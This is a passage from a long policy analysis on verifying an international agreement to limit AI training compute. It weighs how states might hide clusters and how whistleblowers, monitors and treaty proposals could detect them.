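P is the waste heat, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster, and d is the depth over which the warm water mixes. If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 megawatts and the warm water mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake or inlet, the warming could reach 0.7 to 2.4°C, which satellites might detect.

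Transformers in the pods would hum, but a floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them. That would generally put the microphone inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds, so after detecting a hum, the verifier would need to send an underwater vehicle to look.

The best time to detect the project is during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the yards that build pressure vessels. But China has such yards, and a cable laid before the agreement took effect would leave no suspicious activity to detect. Repair ships might still reveal the site later.

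Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would be more likely to use an old mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians could walk in, than to hide chips at sea. That is less reassuring about sites on land. Their calculations are for a very large cluster. A smaller one, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would need only about ten pods and, at Meta's rate, would be interrupted about every five hours.

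### People who know too much

Small sites are harder to see, so the verifier may have to rely more on people who know about them. A whistleblower programme has to give employees a reason to risk reporting, such as a reward or help leaving the country. Baker and colleagues would keep these programmes narrow and out of public view, so an engineer could tell the verifier about a secret training run without giving trade secrets to the press.

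In interviews, by contrast, the verifier chooses whom to question, and it can talk to colleagues separately and compare their answers. If engineers say they spent the spring maintaining a chatbot, they should remember the same breakdowns. Better lie-detection technology might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. The main difficulty with a hidden site is that the verifier has no list of its staff. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. A specialist who left a well-known laboratory and had no visible new job would then attract attention.

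Intelligence agencies would probably learn little by watching a hidden cluster's internet connection, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster and a state can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Purchases, payments and careless conversations are better sources. Agencies may not be able to show their evidence to allies without exposing an informant, but they could use it to decide where to request an inspection, if the agreement allows one.

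All three methods depend on how many people know about the project and how long they have to keep quiet. The earlier formula for independent mechanisms works for people too. If each person has a chance q of exposing the project in a year, the chance that N people expose it within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

With q at 0.1 per cent, an invented figure, the formula gives these results.

| People who know | Two months | One year | Four years |
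|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 3% | 11% |
| 300 | 5% | 26% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 63% | 98% |

A small, quick project is therefore very hard to expose in this way, though a large, slow one is almost certain to leak. The result also depends heavily on q. If fear or loyalty reduced q to 0.01 per cent, 300 people would have only an 11 per cent chance of exposing the project in four years.

N includes only people who know enough to recognise a violation. An electrician may wire the building without learning what it is for, and an engineer may believe that the government has declared the work. People's decisions are also not independent, since one arrest can frighten everyone else. But the secret must be kept from the time the state begins to plan and build, so even a two-month training run may require a year or more of secrecy.

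### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a concealed one could escape them. Using the earlier figure of 10^15 FLOP a second for each chip, and assuming that the cluster runs all year at 40 per cent of its peak speed, its output would be

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year

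Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The hidden cluster could match this in about two months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, near the top of outside estimates for models released by 2025, would take the cluster about four years. The companies have not confirmed these estimates.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP (threshold in the running example) | GPT-4's estimated size | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
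|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 20 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 6 days | 5 months |

The calculation assumes that every chip works on a single run and that nothing goes wrong. A developer would also need computing time for experiments and failed attempts, which would slow the project. But training could also run faster than the table shows, because the figure of 10^15 FLOP a second is for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would then perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and all the times in the table would halve.

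The longer a secret training run lasts, the more likely it is to be exposed. If 300 people knew about the four-year project, and the invented 0.1 per cent figure were right, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them would expose it, not counting any evidence from satellites or customs records. With the same number of people, the chance for the two-month run would be only 5 per cent once training had begun. The result of the four-year project might also be outdated by the time it was ready.

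The threshold in the running example therefore looks too low to enforce with the available detection methods. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could cross 10^25 FLOP within a month, and a verifier has no reliable way to show that such a cluster doesn't exist. If the verifier could expose any hidden cluster of more than 10,000 chips, and any smaller one within a year, it could enforce a threshold of around 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that for 8-bit training. Negotiators could raise the threshold accordingly and leave smaller runs unregulated, but those runs will become more capable as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

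A higher threshold would not cover everything a hidden cluster could do. Ten thousand chips would be more than enough to run a copy of a model the state had trained openly, or to retrain the copy for a purpose the agreement forbids. Retraining would take far less computation than the original training run.

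## Do the mechanisms fail together, and do false alarms add up?

To find a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, a verifier might use satellites, trade records, interviews and spies, hoping that one detects what the others miss. The earlier figure of 88 per cent for six mechanisms, each with a 30 per cent chance of detection, holds if they are independent. They are not independent if one event or weakness can defeat several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Each of the six mechanisms can also raise false alarms, which are signs of violation from a state that is complying.

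### What the layers have in common

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". They formed the layers by taking the mechanisms that looked most robust and grouping those that rest on similar assumptions, with as little overlap between groups as possible. This supports the claim that most layers could work without the others, but it does not show how often two layers would fail at the same time, which depends on what they share when a state attacks them.

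A network tap and a power meter use different methods, but the verifier may analyse both readings on the same trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides have secured. The same cluster might also check the chips' signed records and re-run parts of the training. A state that corrupted the cluster's software could make all three technical layers show no violations.

| What the mechanisms share | What could fail together |
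|---|---|
| Staff whom one government can threaten | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, informants |
| A site that the same government controls | Taps, meters, seals, cameras |
| A chip supplier | Signed records, and re-running on chips of the same model |
| A trusted cluster | Analysis of taps, meters and signed records |
| A device design | Every copy of a tap or sensor |

Baker and colleagues have to assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all work together against the verifier on their government's orders. A company that checks a supplier, by contrast, can usually trust somebody else in the supply chain.

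Even a verifier that owns its chips has to rely on the company that made them. Repeating part of a training run is easiest on the type of chip the developer used, but if the maker has hidden a flaw in that type, the verifier's chips have it too. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on chips from a supplier the verifier trusts. The verifier could also simulate the developer's chip in software, but a specialist warned Baker's team that this costs about 10,000 times as much and would be practical only for very small tests.

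Shared designs create a similar risk. Baker and colleagues want both countries to use monitoring devices with the same simple, published design. A state that found a flaw and kept it secret could then use it against every copy. Nuclear inspectors already rely on shared designs. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States developed two types of seal for domestic use that the IAEA later adopted with very minor changes. Domestic seals mainly guard against thieves and dishonest employees, who have far fewer resources than a government.

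Some connections between mechanisms help the verifier. For example, burying a data centre to hide it from satellites may involve more people, which would make other mechanisms more likely to detect it. The formula for independent mechanisms would then underestimate the overall chance of detection. Nobody has measured whether such effects would outweigh the mechanisms' shared weaknesses.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

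Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by using separate teams. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, each team writes its own program from the same specification. All the programs run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

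Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. If eight programs each failed independently once in a thousand cases, all eight would fail together in one case in 10²⁴. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

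The six layers differ from each other much more than 27 programs written for the same task, so they may share fewer weaknesses. But nobody was trying to make the programs fail, whereas a cheating state would look for ways to defeat several layers at once. The experiment is strong evidence that separate development does not guarantee independence, but a verifier can't use it to estimate how often AI monitoring would fail.

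### A ceiling on detection

A simple model shows how much a common cause could matter. Let c be the chance that one cause defeats every mechanism. If it doesn't, the mechanisms work independently, each with detection probability p. The chance that at least one of n mechanisms detects a violation is then

P(detection) = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

As an invented example, assume a 30 per cent chance (c) that a shared cause makes every mechanism fail, and a 30 per cent chance (p) that each mechanism detects a violation otherwise. Six mechanisms would then detect a violation about 62 per cent of the time, rather than the 88 per cent expected if they failed independently. Adding more mechanisms cannot raise that rate above 70 per cent, because all of them fail in the other 30 per cent of cases.

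| Chance of a common cause | 3 mechanisms | 6 mechanisms | 12 mechanisms | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 59% | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| 30% | 46% | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 50% |

Under the deterrence condition, if the chance of detection falls from 88 to 62 per cent, the largest gain the regime can deter falls from 7.5 times the loss from being caught to about 1.6 times. Adding a seventh mechanism would raise the chance of detection from 62 to 64 per cent, while cutting the chance of a common cause from 30 to 20 per cent would raise it to 71 per cent. A verifier with a limited budget may therefore do better to make its existing mechanisms more independent than to add another.

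A common cause may defeat only some of the layers. Suppose the three technical layers share one weakness and the three layers that rely on people share another, each with a 30 per cent chance of defeating its own group. If the two weaknesses are independent, the chance of detection is about 71 per cent, and the maximum possible chance of detection rises from 70 to 91 per cent.

The model treats a common cause of failure as random, which fits an accident better than a deliberate attack. A state that breaks into the trusted cluster may know that it has succeeded before it starts a secret training run. If it goes ahead only after defeating every mechanism, the verifier will never catch it, even though the model gives a 62 per cent chance of detection. The state would still have to find such a weakness, which has a 30 per cent chance in this example, and be sure that the verifier had not noticed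 the break-in. It is harder to be sure of this when the verifier keeps some mechanisms secret.

### When a compliant state sets off an alarm

Suppose again that the six mechanisms are independent, and that each has a 5 per cent chance a year of raising a false alarm about a compliant state. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Over five years it is 79 per cent. In an agreement between two compliant states, there would be at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years.

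If the verifier acts only when at least two mechanisms raise an alarm in the same year, it will wrongly suspect a compliant state in about 3 per cent of years. But it will miss more real violations. If each mechanism has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least two detect it is 58 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for at least one.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often states cheat. Suppose the verifier watches 100 states for a year and ten of them cheat. If it acted on any single alarm, it would catch about nine of the ten cheaters and wrongly suspect about 24 of the 90 compliant states, so only 27 per cent of its suspicions would be correct. If it waited for two alarms, it would catch about six cheaters and wrongly suspect three compliant states, and 66 per cent of its suspicions would be correct.

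| When the verifier acts | Compliant years with a false alarm | Violations detected | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 26% | 88% | 27% |
| Two alarms | 3% | 58% | 66% |
| Three alarms | 0.2% | 26% | 93% |

How people interpret an alarm depends on how much they already trust the state. An American analyst who put the chance of Chinese cheating at 40 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent after one alarm, while one who started at 1 per cent would raise it to only 3 per cent. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. An alarm that inspectors never fully explain would give them a good opportunity to do so.

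False alarms can also share a cause. A bad software update might set off the taps, meters and classifier on the same day, and a verifier that waits for any two alarms would treat this as strong evidence. The verifier could instead require one alarm from a device and one from a person. With the same figures, this rule would wrongly implicate a compliant state in about 2 per cent of years but detect only 43 per cent of violations.

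### How sensitive should an alarm be?

The best false-alarm rates measured so far are far above a 5 per cent chance per year. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. The test was too short to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 5,000 chips would raise about 570 false alarms an hour. The method for detecting training from a whole data centre's power use gave false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations, or about three a day. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the rate for each observation would have to fall to about one in two million. Software would have to combine many readings and discard harmless explanations before anyone treated the result as an alarm.

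Nuclear inspectors face the same choice when the amount of material they measure differs from the amount in a plant's records. The IAEA typically sets the limit for this difference at two or three standard deviations of the measurement error, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant exceeds the lower limit 4.6 per cent of the time and the higher one 0.3 per cent. But if someone removes an amount equal to three standard deviations, inspectors have an 84 per cent chance of noticing with the lower limit and only a 50 per cent chance with the higher one. The agency's safeguards glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitably small chance of a false alarm.

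If each of the six AI mechanisms had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year instead of 5 per cent, a verifier that acted on any single alarm would wrongly suspect a compliant state in only 6 per cent of years. Its suspicions would be correct 63 per cent of the time, almost as often as if it waited for two alarms. This assumes that the verifier can reduce false alarms without detecting fewer violations, which would take better instruments or more data.

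Collecting more data reduces only random errors. A power meter that always reads 3 per cent low will still read 3 per cent low after a year of averaging. At a site with 5,000 busy chips, that error could hide the electricity used by about 150 of them.

A state can also exploit poor measurement. The IAEA recognises a concealment method in which someone removes nuclear material and relies on large measurement errors to hide the loss. An AI developer might similarly keep untidy records or tolerate faulty equipment, causing so many false alarms that the verifier raises its alarm thresholds or no longer investigates them all.

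### From a question to a shutdown

The graduated responses outlined earlier let the verifier act on a single alarm without punishing anyone. The first step is a request for clarification. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms control studies that recommend a permanent commission of experts for such questions. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors would investigate the suspicious site by applying the normal checks more intensively. They could interview more staff, examine more chips or re-run more of the training. In nuclear plants, the IAEA responds to some unclear findings by having the material recounted, which is slow and expensive, so honest operators have another reason to keep good records.

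If doubts remain, the verifier could ask for more intrusive checks. A test that normally reports only pass or fail might release a few kilobytes of detail, though that could reveal part of an algorithm. People could also examine the developer's code and data directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the developer's own employees and let the verifier's staff see the code only as a last resort.

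A temporary shutdown would stop any violation on the chips concerned, but it wouldn't affect a hidden data centre. How much evidence a shutdown should require depends partly on how much harm it would do. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed, as Knight and Leveson report. Delaying a train is worth it to avoid a collision. At $2 an hour for each H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 5,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $3.4 million, and idling 100,000 would cost about $67 million. The developer might care more about falling two weeks behind its competitors.

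Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many ambiguous violations, hoping that none will be clear enough to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. If each of five incidents carried a 20 per cent chance of the full penalty, a state responsible for all five would have a 67 per cent chance of receiving it at least once. A compliant state with five false alarms would face the same risk, so this response makes sense only where false alarms are rare.

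Investigating after one alarm can give better results than waiting for a second. Suppose an investigation confirms 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. A verifier that investigates after any single alarm would then detect 71 per cent of violations and wrongly accuse a compliant state in only about 1 per cent of years. If one state in ten cheats, 86 per cent of the verifier's accusations would be correct. Waiting for a second alarm gives worse results on all three measures. But the verifier would still investigate a compliant state in a quarter of years, and each investigation risks exposing secrets.

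A cheat would try to drag out each step. It might take two weeks to answer a question, four to arrange a visit and six to negotiate more intrusive checks. In those 12 weeks, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold in the running example. If the first alarm came halfway through a six-month training run, the run would be almost finished before the verifier could demand a shutdown.

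The agreement could limit the delay by setting a deadline for each step and letting the verifier prepare a visit while it waits for an explanation. Missing a deadline could trigger a temporary shutdown, which would be easier for a compliant state to accept than an automatic finding of guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might store some sensitive data for only a few days to protect users' privacy, so to preserve evidence, developers would have to suspend deletion as soon as an alarm is raised.

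### Making the mechanisms fail separately

IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2007), an international standard for control systems important to safety, requires independent systems to guard against common-cause failures. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to the trusted cluster, which many of the technical mechanisms rely on.

The verifier could run the same check on computers from different suppliers and compare the results. Baker and colleagues think this could expose a backdoor, a hidden way to control a chip, unless the suppliers had coordinated their backdoors. Different teams could operate the two sets of computers, so that one bribed administrator could not corrupt both. Keeping the monitoring devices off the internet would make it harder for one intrusion to reach thousands of them. Separate bodies could receive whistleblowers' reports and conduct interviews, though this would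 not help if employees were too frightened to speak to either.

Separation has drawbacks. A second trusted cluster is another place secrets could leak from, and both governments would have to examine every additional design. Software may be the cheapest part to duplicate. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in writing many versions of a program now that language models have made this much cheaper. But if the same model writes every version, it may repeat the same mistake, much as the students did.

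Adversarial testing could show whether the separation works. Testers usually attack one device at a time, but some should look for a single weakness that defeats several. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA's Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

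AI verification would have a much lower standard to meet, so common causes should be easier to detect. Testers who tried to cheat 50 times would expect to evade all six mechanisms about 6 times if the mechanisms were independent, and about 19 times if there were a 30 per cent chance of a common cause. That difference is large enough to notice. Making the attempts realistic would be difficult. Testers can attack a trusted cluster much as a government would, but they can't threaten engineers with prison, so estimates of how often whistleblower programmes and interviews fail together would still involve a lot of guesswork.

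## How long would a regime hold as less compute is needed?

The chances of detection calculated so far apply to a regime at a single moment. They would fall over time even if inspectors made no mistakes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A project that needs a conspicuous data centre today may fit into an ordinary building a few years from now.

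### How fast the target shrinks

Researchers keep improving model designs, training methods and data, so reaching a given level of capability takes fewer FLOP each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The range is so wide partly because the estimates measure different things. Figures of about 3 and about 6 describe general progress in the field, while those from 16 to 60 are for catching up, where a developer only has to match what another has already achieved.

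A secret project would often be catching up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow American work. A follower can adopt efficiency gains the leader has already proven, and can learn from blog posts and stolen secrets.

The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the state could start two years later and get the same capability with a ninth of the computation, in about five months. If it fell sixfold each year, the run would need a thirty-sixth of the computation and take about 40 days. At the catching-up rates, the run would take between ten hours and six days.

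A cheat may therefore do better by waiting. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the quickest approach is to wait 16 months and then train for 11. This takes 27 months, compared with 48 if training starts immediately. Waiting also makes the project harder to expose. In the earlier example with 300 people who know about the training, the chance that someone reveals it falls from 70 per cent over four years to 24 per cent over 11 months.

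Newer chips add to the problem because they do more work per watt, so the same computing capacity fits into a smaller building. A verifier that tracks chip production can keep new chips out of a hidden cluster, but someone could still carry in a better algorithm on a memory stick.

These calculations leave out the compute a developer needs for experiments and for serving the finished model. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The fastest rates also can't last, because if the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take less than one chip after three years.

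Another omission, the compute used to run a model after training, favours cheaters. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its owner uses more compute on each answer, for example by having it reason for longer or try many times. A limit on training compute does not restrict this extra use.

How useful it is to reach an old target depends on the agreement. In the running example, both countries keep training openly, so a model that matched today's best would be out of date in two years. In a pause, the best permitted models do not improve, while a secret project gets closer to them every month.

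### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide the verifier's work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and ask how effective each would be if a violation needed fewer and fewer chips.

As less compute is needed, the search for hidden chips fails first. Monitoring known chips still works well, because inspectors check each chip individually and a smaller violation does not make any one chip harder to check. It does cost more, since more owners could break the rules. If the monitoring fails, the operator can still cut the power to a whole building from one point. Tracking new chips also works for some time, although stealing enough of them in transit gets easier as the number needed falls, and a secret chip factory might eventually become possible.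 Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres a verifier would be looking for by then.

Tracking also helps the verifier search for hidden chips. If no new chips escape tracking, the verifier only has to find those that a state hid before the agreement began, and it can keep looking for the same chips for years.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate when the search would fail, but a simple formula shows what the date depends on. Let D be the compute that a dangerous capability needs when the agreement begins, H the most that a hidden cluster could perform before the verifier found it, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. The regime holds for

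T = ln(D / H) / ln(g) years

As an invented example, suppose that the capability needs 10^28 FLOP at first and that a state could hide a cluster for one year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.7 years | 16.4 years |
| 3 times | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 6 times | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 16 times | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

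If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a search good enough to reduce the largest hidden cluster from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would make the regime last two years longer. Slowing the fall to a factor of 1.5 each year would add almost seven years. This is why several proposals would regulate research as well as chips.

### A limit of sixteen chips

The strictest of these is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would have covered some models that anyone can download today, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. States would also have to move their AI chips into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than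 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together anywhere else.

Sixteen chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner who kept to the 16-chip limit could not easily break the ban. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so enforcing the lower threshold would depend much more on owners' willingness to report what they do.

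A low training threshold leaves a wide margin between what the treaty forbids and what is dangerous, which efficiency gains then reduce. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four proposals that ban training above a specified size set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or about four years if it falls by a factor of 6. A low threshold does not make a hidden cluster easier to find, however, because ten thousand secret chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days.

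Under the draft, the owner would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine, and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is about the simplest check in the field, but also among the most expensive, because the owner could no longer use the chips even to serve existing models. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, idling a million H100s would mean losing about $17.5 billion of computing a year. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, regards switching chips off as a last resort.

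The institute admits that the treaty would also give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian rule. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable and thinks the actual danger is greater. The main objection to the draft is that a government that does not share that view has little reason to accept such large drawbacks.

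A state could also try to get around the limit by training one model across many small clusters that each comply with it. For example, 625 groups of 16 chips would have as many chips as the hidden cluster of 10,000. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but he thinks skilled adversaries might evade the providers.

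### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed changing the chips themselves. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday present their plan as a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. Some could have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits. As the new chips became available, states would retire the old ones.

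The plan would make the rule easier to check because inspectors would examine a new chip's design and factory once, rather than monitor its use for years. People would also keep the AI services they already use, so a pause would cost the economy much less than switching chips off. Chips built for one model are unattractive today because developers often replace their models, but a pause would remove that drawback.

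The paper says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician, estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months. If that means 500,000 chip-months, and training becomes three times more efficient each year, the same job would take about nine chip-months after ten years, or two chips working for less than five months. This extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it rules out a ten-year pause unless progress slows sharply. If efficiency improved 1.5 times a year instead, the job would still need about 1,700 chips for five months.

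The pause itself would slow progress, because researchers would have fewer and fewer chips to test new training methods on. The plan would allow some training in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare their work and do it openly. The most important unknown in the plan is how far progress would slow, which depends largely on how much good research people can do on a few old chips.

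The main practical objection is that, until the old chips are gone, verifiers would have to find and register nearly all of them and confirm that they were not training models. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. He is optimistic about finding the chips because companies keep records of such expensive equipment and claim it on their taxes. That is a good argument about American companies, but a government that wanted to hide chips could keep them out of its own tax records.

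According to the Mint article, the companies behind the approved models could become privileged monopolists, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for a long agreement. The plan also leaves open what people might achieve by running approved models for longer or in greater numbers.

### Can anyone verify that research has stopped?

Both proposals would last longer if researchers stopped finding better training methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could support such limits. Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, leaves open which research it should forbid.

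Experiments are harder to detect than large training runs. In an earlier study, Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at a larger scale.

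In one of Scher's mechanisms, inspectors would review the code of training runs on declared chips and look for methods that nobody had published or registered before the agreement. A state that secretly discovered a better algorithm would risk exposure if it used the algorithm in a large declared run. Software could do most of the reviewing and report only whether it had found a forbidden method, which would protect the developer's other secrets. The state could still use the algorithm on hidden chips.

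People would be easier to monitor than experiments, at least for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could matter to frontier progress. Verifiers could interview them, place auditors in their companies and reward whistleblowers. A US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for surprise searches, because it lets inspectors demand access to any site at short notice. No member has ever invoked this provision, so it offers little evidence about how well such a rule could be enforced.

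Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce yearly gains from 3 times to about 1.1 times, and the regime in the first column of the table would hold for 40 years instead of four. But Scher calls his figure speculative, and progress might slow less than effort because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

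Automating AI research could make the regime fail entirely. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts, so interviews and whistleblowers would become much less useful. In September, Anthropic claimed that Claude already "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, which suggests that this could happen soon. However, people still supervise that work, and Anthropic made the measurement itself.

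The strongest objection is that a system for monitoring scientists, reading their code and searching their homes could also help a government suppress its critics or stop harmless research. Scher acknowledges this danger and thinks it is small for whistleblower programmes, but that some other mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, which may be the one way automation makes the task easier.

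### Plan A and its clock

The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, would let AI advance much further before pausing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the group's Plan A, in which the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Research stays legal but becomes transparent.

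Openness would bring more of AI's benefits sooner and avoid policing scientists, though inspectors would still need extensive access. Both governments could also see how fast training was becoming more efficient. But any secret project could use the same methods, so openness would do little to slow the regime's erosion.

Gan, an economist, calculated how long two countries would want to keep such a pause. In his model, the leading country stops when its rival is six months behind. At first the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new results. The leader has roughly that long to notice and respond. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. After two years, the rival would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

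The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, and with the values Gan chose, the cost becomes too high when catching up takes less than 6.9 months.

| Assumption | How long both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
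| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan presents his figures as an illustration, since he had to assume what each country gains and loses, and he counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might reveal. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The result also supports limiting chip production during a pause, which would help the regime hold for longer.

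Such a limit would also make the restart safer. If compute doubled every six months for five years, the two countries would end the pause with about a thousand times as much as they had at the start. Under Gan's assumptions, research at a given level of capability would then be 32 times as fast.

The most serious objection to Plan A is that it would pause AI development late. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train can run on a few, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Under Plan A, both countries would have models as capable as top experts by 2035. The verifier would have to prevent both large training runs and the misuse of these models on very small clusters. The LessWrong post *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* adds that more capable models speed up work on their successors, so a pause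 at a higher capability level leaves other countries less time to respond to a breakout.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Plan A team, suggests a more modest start. It may be better, the paper argues, for the US government to regulate American companies first and extend the rules to other countries later. One option would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, and a company is unlikely to work on its most valuable secrets if it has to publish them. The same approach could suit an international agreement, since inspectors can measure shares of compute more easily than they can judge researchers'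 intentions.

### Preventing it or buying time

A government might hope to use such a regime to prevent dangerous AI for as long as the danger exists, or to gain a few years to prepare for it.

By the formula above, a regime can hold indefinitely only if efficiency gains stop completely or no hidden chips remain, and no verifier could confirm either condition. The draft treaty comes closest to aiming for an indefinite regime. It would keep the ban until developers could build superintelligent AI safely, which its authors think might take decades. Even this regime would need to last only until research made it unnecessary. But a single failure before then could be fatal, so such a regime needs strict thresholds, limits on research and an early start.

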